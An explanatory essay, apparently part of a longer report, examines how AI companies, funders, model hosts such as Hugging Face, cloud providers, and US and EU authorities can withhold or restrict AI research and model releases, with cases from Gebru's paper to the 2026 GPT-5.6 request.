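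OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 from the day it announced the model in March 2023, but left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report. In the report, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons, but did not say which details it withheld for which reason.

### From draft to decision

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind do not seem to publish their full rules for publication review. Google's procedure in 2020 is the best documented, because Reuters described internal documents about it that December. A researcher submitted a draft, and colleagues checked it for problems such as trade secrets. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said the review required two weeks.

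That year Google added a review for "sensitive topics", including face analysis and the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they began such work. This let the company influence a project before it began, as a funder can, and it could still ask for changes at the end. A manager told researchers who had studied recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges.

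At a company with such rules, the voice-cloning researcher might first need permission to study impersonation. Reviewers would then check her draft for trade secrets, and lawyers and press officers might read it after them. They could approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. She could submit it to NeurIPS or post it on arXiv only after it was approved.

The other companies have disclosed less:

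- Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal council, co-chaired by two of its executives, that evaluates research and projects. The company does not seem to publish how often the council objects.
- OpenAI's charter of 2018 predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Miles Brundage, who had helped write several versions of its publication policy, left in October 2024 partly because he found the constraints too tight. He still thought it reasonable for companies to have some. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team he had led, which studied readiness for highly capable AI.
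- Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.
- Meta added a further review for papers from FAIR, its fundamental research laboratory, according to an October 2025 report in The Information.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. They discussed the energy used in training, the biases in internet text, and the danger that readers would trust fluent but meaningless output.

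Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Dean said that she had submitted it one day before the conference deadline and that it ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. Gebru asked who had objected and set conditions for staying. Google treated her message as a resignation, but she said the company had fired her.

Dean's scientific criticisms may have had some merit, but a conference reviewer could have raised them, and the authors could have answered by adding references. The complaint about notice was weaker, because other Google researchers said the company often approved papers at short notice. Demanding withdrawal was a severe response to faults the authors could have corrected. The subject therefore probably mattered too, since Google was building such models into its products.

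The refusal also failed to keep the paper from the public. Bender did not work for Google, and the paper appeared at the conference in March 2021, by which time the dispute had made it famous. In February, Google had put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise them (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). It dismissed Mitchell the next day, saying she had broken its security rules.

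### DeepMind's rules of 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the scientists said the purpose was to protect the company's lead. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals and that certain papers faced a six-month embargo. The Financial Times described these as "strategic" papers on generative AI.

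A six-month delay is long in this field. It would have kept Google's BERT paper of October 2018 private until April 2019, three months after a Korean team actually posted a biomedical version of the model.

Some of the scientists' complaints were about reputation. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work in which Google's models performed worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind reportedly stopped one paper, on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, because it might look like retaliation against a rival.

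DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to wider research. A person close to the company also told the Financial Times that DeepMind did not block papers on security vulnerabilities, and published them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw. The scientists' account could still be true, because managers could have refused one paper despite a policy that allowed it. Waiting for OpenAI to fix ChatGPT would have been responsible, and security conferences expect this. But once OpenAI had fixed the flaws, DeepMind would have had little safety reason to hold the paper back.

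One reason to hold research back is commercial. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT-2 on it. A company that pays for research has no general duty to give it to competitors. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that papers of interest to competitors now face stricter review.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the rules would deprive other researchers of important work. She doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, so readily. Her example only partly fits, because the reported embargo concerned generative AI. But DeepMind had already become more guarded about AlphaFold. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the code, and more than 1,000 scientists protested. DeepMind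 released the code that November for non-commercial use.

Commercial secrecy can delay publication of a dangerous method even if nobody has considered its dangers, but it is an unreliable form of restraint. A reviewer who looks for ideas that competitors want might hold back a cheaper way to train models and approve a fraud technique with no commercial value.

Strict rules may also make it harder for a company to keep staff. According to figures from Zeki, which analyses the movement of AI talent, DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly 12, and a quarter of those leaving went to Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The comparison with other companies does not clearly support this. Anthropic has said it generally keeps its capabilities research private,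 yet it had the best ratio, at 22 to 1. Pay and the chance to join a fast-growing company could explain much of the movement.

### OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI's economists complained about limits on publishing politically awkward findings. Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025, frustrated by limits on what he could publish, and at least one other member of the team also left. In a farewell message quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on a WIRED investigation, he described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, OpenAI had reportedly become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace.

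Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in a message to staff that the company should discuss hard subjects, but should also build solutions because it was putting the technology into the world. OpenAI does have that responsibility, but it could publish the problem first, and other people might solve it sooner if they knew about it.

*AI Politics 13*, by Saunders, summarises more specific allegations that the New York Times journalist Jasmine Sun reported in spring 2026. Anonymous sources told her that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy and lobbying work, had stopped or sidelined five projects on AI's environmental effects, the gender gap among ChatGPT users, differences between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane did not deny dropping some kinds of research, and told Sun, "We want to do applied physics,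 not theoretical physics."

It is unclear how far these five projects had progressed, and hiding finished results would be more serious than dropping a plan. Every company has to choose among possible studies, and Saunders himself accepts that long-run forecasts may be premature. But counting a company's own users by gender or region is practical and fairly easy, so Lehane's preference for applied work does not explain why a company would avoid it.

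OpenAI's economists still publish research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* reports a study of more than 1,800 scientists who used ChatGPT in a summer pilot. Those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken them nearly twice as long without AI. OpenAI released the finding in November 2026 alongside a plan to give more researchers free access. The finding may well be correct, but readers cannot tell whether the company would have published a disappointing one.

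Selective publication can mislead even if every paper is accurate. Suppose a company completes 100 studies of its products' effects, and half have unfavourable results. If it publishes all 50 favourable studies and 10 of the unfavourable ones, about 17 per cent of the published papers will be unfavourable instead of 50 per cent.

Outsiders can't easily repeat these studies, because only the company has complete records of how people use its products. Many of the people qualified to do them also work in the industry. Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind have hired prominent economists, and that senior researchers can earn up to $925,000 a year. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, said he hoped the companies wanted economists for more than promoting the companies' views.

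Anthropic has published some uncomfortable results. Saunders mentions its research on people who regretted letting Claude make personal decisions for them, and an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude understood their work less well. He adds that Anthropic is open partly as a strategy, because its brand depends on openness. Concern for reputation can therefore also lead a company to publish, at least if its customers expect it to be candid.

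### Who supervises the people who find the problems?

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move an AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, which handles lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) puts the team at roughly 90 people. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Some members feared losing their independence and their access to the engineers who build Gemini. They asked to join teams that were staying at DeepMind, but the company refused.

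Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on safety. But in *Building for our AI future*, Google had said it was moving such teams into DeepMind in 2024 so that they would be close to where it builds its models. Google (2026) describes its approach to responsible AI as "fully embedded" in research and product development, an approach that will be harder to maintain from another division.

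Under this reorganisation, people who look for bad news about Google's models will report to executives whose job includes protecting the company's public standing. This does not prove that anyone will suppress a paper, but it creates the same conflict of interest that is behind the complaints about Lehane at OpenAI.

### Sorting the cases by motive

The table groups the main cases by the most likely motive.

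| Likely motive | What the company held back | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model | OpenAI's stated reason, followed by a full release |
| Safety and commercial advantage | Technical details of GPT-4 | OpenAI gave both reasons |
| Safety and commercial advantage | Anthropic's research on capabilities | Anthropic gave safety as the reason, but secrecy also protects its lead |
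| Commercial advantage | DeepMind's "strategic" papers | Accounts by current and former staff |
| Reputation | Results unflattering to Google's models | Accounts by former staff |
| Reputation | OpenAI's economic studies | Anonymous accounts, while OpenAI cites a preference for applied work and solutions |
| Disputed | Gebru's paper | Google cited quality, but its critics suspected reputation |
| Disputed | DeepMind's paper on ChatGPT | Staff cited relations with a rival, while a person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks such papers |

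These cases are a biased sample. An employee who thinks her company has buried an embarrassing result has a reason to call a journalist, while one who agrees that a method is dangerous will probably keep quiet, so the true share of safety cases could be higher than the table shows. On the other hand, a company may get credit for announcing that it withheld a model for safety, but it is unlikely to announce that it withheld a paper to avoid bad publicity.

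Suppose the voice-cloning researcher writes two papers. The first describes how to copy a voice from one second of speech. The second shows that her employer's cloning service lets most fraudsters through. The company's reviewers can refuse both on the grounds that they would help criminals, since even the second would show them which service to use. That concern may be sincere and also help the company avoid embarrassment.

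People outside the company couldn't tell the two refusals apart, because they would see neither. ICLR publishes the reviews of papers it rejects, and an author rejected by a journal can complain in public, but this researcher may not be free even to mention that her papers exist. If a company publishes no dangerous papers, its review may work well, or it may never have done such research.

A company could make a safety reason more credible by promising to publish the second paper once it has repaired the service, since the danger would then largely have passed. It could also show both papers in confidence to experts with no stake in the company. If it refused to do either, outsiders would have good reason to suspect another motive.

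### Private sharing between companies

Companies could show one another research they do not want to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This suits a dangerous method, because the companies that need a defence can learn about the method without it being made public. DeepMind could have given OpenAI its findings on ChatGPT this way.

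The members have not published the full agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how much members must share. Private sharing also does little to get embarrassing results disclosed, because a company may be even less willing to show them to a competitor than to the public. Users would still not know which products had failed, and the sharing would not help universities, smaller companies or regulators outside the group.

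### Outside reviewers and a register of studies

A small outside panel could read the papers that a company refuses to publish, along with its reasons, without making the papers public. Each year, the panel could report how many papers the company held back for safety, for commercial reasons and for reputation, and it could object if a stated reason looked false. To save time, it could examine a random sample, as the new US biology board may do with scientists' statements that its rules don't cover their work.

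Such a panel would probably do most to distinguish the three motives, but it would depend on the company for access. If the company chose and paid the members, they would have the same conflict of interest as the corporate gatekeepers described at the start. The panel would also miss studies that managers had discouraged at the planning stage.

A register of studies would help with that problem. Saunders compares OpenAI with pharmaceutical companies, which for decades did not publish failed trials. Reforms after the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx forced them to disclose more, although he notes that compliance is still partial. AI companies could register studies of their products' effects before collecting data, with a date for reporting the results. Such a rule fits safety tests and research on users better than exploratory work, where even the title might reveal a trade secret. It should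 also allow companies to delay publishing details that would help an attacker.

### Protecting staff who speak out

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has buried a result, but many sign agreements that discourage them from talking. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a rule that departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Google changed its position in November 2026 after Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind engineer, spoke out despite a lifetime non-disparagement clause. *'Nice face of the devil'* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive then told UK staff the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving.

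Liguori complained about Google's cloud contract with Israel, not about an unpublished paper. A promise to tolerate criticism probably does not release former employees from their duty of confidentiality, so the voice-cloning researcher could call her old employer careless but not safely reveal her test results.

California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities. This might cover a suppressed finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It is unlikely to cover a study of job losses or voice-cloning fraud, so most of the known disputes would fall outside it.

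Legal protection works best when an employee can report to someone able to judge the work. A journalist may not know whether a method is too dangerous to print, and publishing it to expose a cover-up could cause the harm that the company claimed to fear. A regulator or an outside panel could read the paper in confidence first. A company's concern for its reputation can extend even to papers it has no contractual right to review. The New York Times reported that in 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, about a paper she had co-written that seemed to criticise the company. Toner worked at Georgetown University, so she did not need OpenAI's approval to publish.

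## Who else could refuse a machine learning project?

Outside publishing, governments have the most power to refuse a machine learning project. In June 2026 the US government forced one leading AI company to take its best models offline and persuaded another to delay a release. Funders, sites that host models and companies that rent out computers can also refuse work, but mainly from academics, hobbyists and small firms. The largest companies pay for their own research and control much of their own computing.

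### Research funders

The US National Science Foundation, which supports much of the country's academic computer science, says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI research. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, roughly seven times as much. Philanthropies give even less. Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest foundations in the field, offered about $40 million in 2025 for technical research on AI safety.

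A condition on these grants would apply to professors, their doctoral students and small non-profits. It would probably apply to the student with the voice-cloning system while she was at university, but not after she took a job at an AI company. A funder in biology can stop more projects because laboratories in that field often have no other source of funding.

Researchers who want money from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI must first describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines responds, and the institute releases the money only when this review is complete. The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey by the scheme's organisers, 58 per cent of the researchers felt the review had influenced the design of their project.

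A standard clause in US Defense Department contracts forbids the contractor to release unclassified information about the work without an official's approval, although work that both sides have agreed is fundamental research can be exempt. The clause protects military information, and it could keep a dangerous AI method from being released only if the method came from contract work that was not exempt.

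Civilian funders mostly favor openness over restraint and expect researchers to share their papers and data. There seems to be no public case of a funder refusing an AI grant because someone could misuse the results.

### How Hugging Face restricts a model

Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models. According to Nvidia, it has more than 3 million models and 18 million users. Users mainly share weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without asking its maker.

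The company's first terms of service, in 2021, let it remove anything at its sole discretion but gave little detail about what it would remove. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, trace how the rules grew. A content policy of August 2022 covered comments and discussions but set no standards for models. In June 2023 the company extended its list of restricted content to models. The list included sexual content without the consent of the people shown and material that promotes weapons development. The current policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, also restricts content designed to gain unauthorised access to computer systems.

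Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, from 2023, lists four steps for a model that users have flagged as high risk. The company can make the model less visible, ask its author to gate it, ask the author to make it private, or, as the last step, remove it by disabling access.

Gating means that people must request access before they can download something. It is usually much weaker than the managed access that IBBIS runs for the protein data. The author decides whether to turn gating on, and users agree to the author's terms and share their contact details. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains that the site accepts every request automatically unless the author chooses to review them by hand. A fraudster could therefore get the student's gated voice model by typing a name and ticking a box, unless she reviewed the requests herself.

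### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face's best-known refusal came in the summer of 2022, before it had a content policy. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained an existing language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. He called the result GPT-4chan, let it post more than 30,000 messages there, and put it on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

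Three days later Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, criticised the experiment but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and made it harder for non-specialists to use. According to The Gradient, the company hurriedly built a gating feature, then soon removed access altogether. Its staff said in a public discussion, *Conditions for availability*, that they could find no licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

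Some research on GPT-4chan was worth protecting. The model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, an odd result that other researchers wanted to examine, and one user suggested that it could help detect hate speech. But a company that could not vet applicants had to give access to everyone or no one, the same choice the US government had faced over the H5N1 papers.

The company had also missed an earlier chance to keep the first copy of the model off its site. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports Delangue as saying that Hugging Face would probably have tried to discourage Kilcher if he had asked. But a member of Delangue's staff wrote in the discussion that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and that it should have asked him to wait. Both statements could be true if Kilcher had told the company about the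 model but not about the experiment on 4chan.

### What Hugging Face leaves up

Gorwa and Veale write that a host can judge a model by what its author intends, what people have done with it, or what they could do with it. Intention is the easiest to check because the author usually describes it on the model's page. The other two take investigation or technical foresight.

Recent cases suggest that Hugging Face relies heavily on a model's stated purpose when deciding whether to host it. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the site had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. But in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, and many remained. These are only about 0.2 per cent of its models, and people may want an unrestricted model to write fiction or test their own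 security. Still, an attacker can use such a model regardless of how its author describes it.

Enforcement has been uneven too. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed models that imitated Xi singing while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

A more serious failure involved Hugging Face's Spaces, which let visitors run a model in their browser. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics tested nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces, and seven readily undressed a picture of a clothed woman. It also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces and found signs of output checks in 3 per cent of them. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain. She wrote that Hugging Face had acknowledged a gap in safeguards but said it was technically unable to filter requests or scan outputs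 across the whole platform.

Hugging Face could check the most popular tools by hand, as researchers at AI Forensics did. Their *Unmoderated by Design* describes a simple test that used a single prompt on an AI-generated picture. Hugging Face's policy already banned the kind of images the test looked for.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion (Fortune's *It's official* (2026)). It has promised to keep the platform open to the whole AI industry. Nvidia can afford more moderators, but it sells more chips when more people run their own models, so it has a commercial reason to keep models available.

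### After the weights have been copied

More than 1,000 people downloaded GPT-4chan before Hugging Face blocked it. Users soon posted links to copies on the Internet Archive, and one company announced that it would keep backups of controversial models. The block didn't affect existing copies, but it made GPT-4chan harder to find and ended one-click use, which probably put off casual users.

In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from the companies that process its payments. Payment companies can thus force a refusal without hosting anything. But Civitai gave uploaders some time before the models disappeared, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had organised to copy them to Hugging Face. A model is easier to resubmit elsewhere than a paper, since nobody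 at the second site has to accept it first.

A copied model can also stay dangerous longer than exploit code, which becomes less useful as people fix the flaw. A voice-cloning model will work as well next year as it does today, unless banks and families learn to distrust a familiar voice. Deleting a Space is more effective than deleting weights, because visitors use the model without receiving a copy, but the Space's author can still move it to another host.

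### Companies that rent out computers

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them from cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A cloud company knows who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can measure electricity use and the traffic between machines. It does not normally read the customer's code or data, because its contracts promise confidentiality and customers often encrypt their files. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers could use what they know and can measure to identify very large training runs without reading anyone's data.

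A supplier can easily see how large a project is. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A chip that manages 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would need almost 800 years to do that many, so a developer would need about 10,000 chips to finish in a month. Any supplier would notice an order that large. But the voice-cloning student might need only eight chips for a week, and her bill would look the same as the bill for a student classifying birdsong.

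Cloud contracts generally let the supplier suspend a customer who breaks the law or its rules on acceptable use. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, including how much storage the customer used, and had not looked at the customer's content. By the time Microsoft acted, according to The Guardian, the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre.

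This case concerned surveillance. No cloud company seems to have publicly refused a training run because the resulting model would be dangerous. The case does show that a supplier can act on its own records, although this one needed journalists to tell it what to look for.

Suppliers have much less hold over the leading AI companies. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and Meta and xAI have built large data centres of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, partly from their own investors. Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. If these suppliers refused, they would lose money on both the rent and the investment. OpenAI has also signed contracts with several competing suppliers, so no single supplier could easily stop its research.

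The US government can block chip sales that a supplier would rather make. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. These controls affect research as well as products because they limit what a laboratory can train. However, they depend on where the customer is, not on whether a particular project is dangerous.

### The American requests of June 2026

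*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 25 June 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials acted because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful cybersecurity skills.

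Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI announced the model the next day and gave it to about 20 organisations, which it did not name. The government cleared a wider release on 7 July, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The request therefore delayed general access by about two weeks.

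OpenAI may not have felt free to decline. In an executive order that month, the government had asked companies to let it see new models 30 days before general release (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*), but the testing scheme was supposed to be voluntary. Two weeks before the request to OpenAI, though, the government had sent its main rival, Anthropic, a directive under export-control law, and Anthropic had taken its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for every customer, which gave OpenAI good reason to agree.

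The request to OpenAI concerned only the product. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6, and nothing in the reports suggests that it had to stop using the model internally or pause work on the next one. The directive to Anthropic restricted some work inside the company as well as sales. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that some Anthropic employees were still barred from the company's best models in late June, so they could not use them in their research. They may have been barred because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague as an export.

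The government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies on the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 a few days later (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). Officials had shown that they could stop a release quickly, but they had not published a standard for when they would do so.

### The European Commission's power over the market

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes restriction and withdrawal as measures for serious cases. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail. A provider that ignores a request risks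 a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission does not yet seem to have made a company withdraw a model. Italy's data protection authority came closer in March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. The authority acted under privacy law, and only after the product had reached the public.

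Article 93 likewise applies to products. According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that gives away a model's weights to promote its business could therefore meet this definition. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and it does not generally cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the voice-cloning student published her method, the Commission could not use Article 93 to make her take the paper down.

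The European Commission may still hear of a large project before training ends, because a company must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold of 10^25 calculations. The Commission can then ask questions and prepare an evaluation, but it cannot restrict the model until the company supplies it in Europe.
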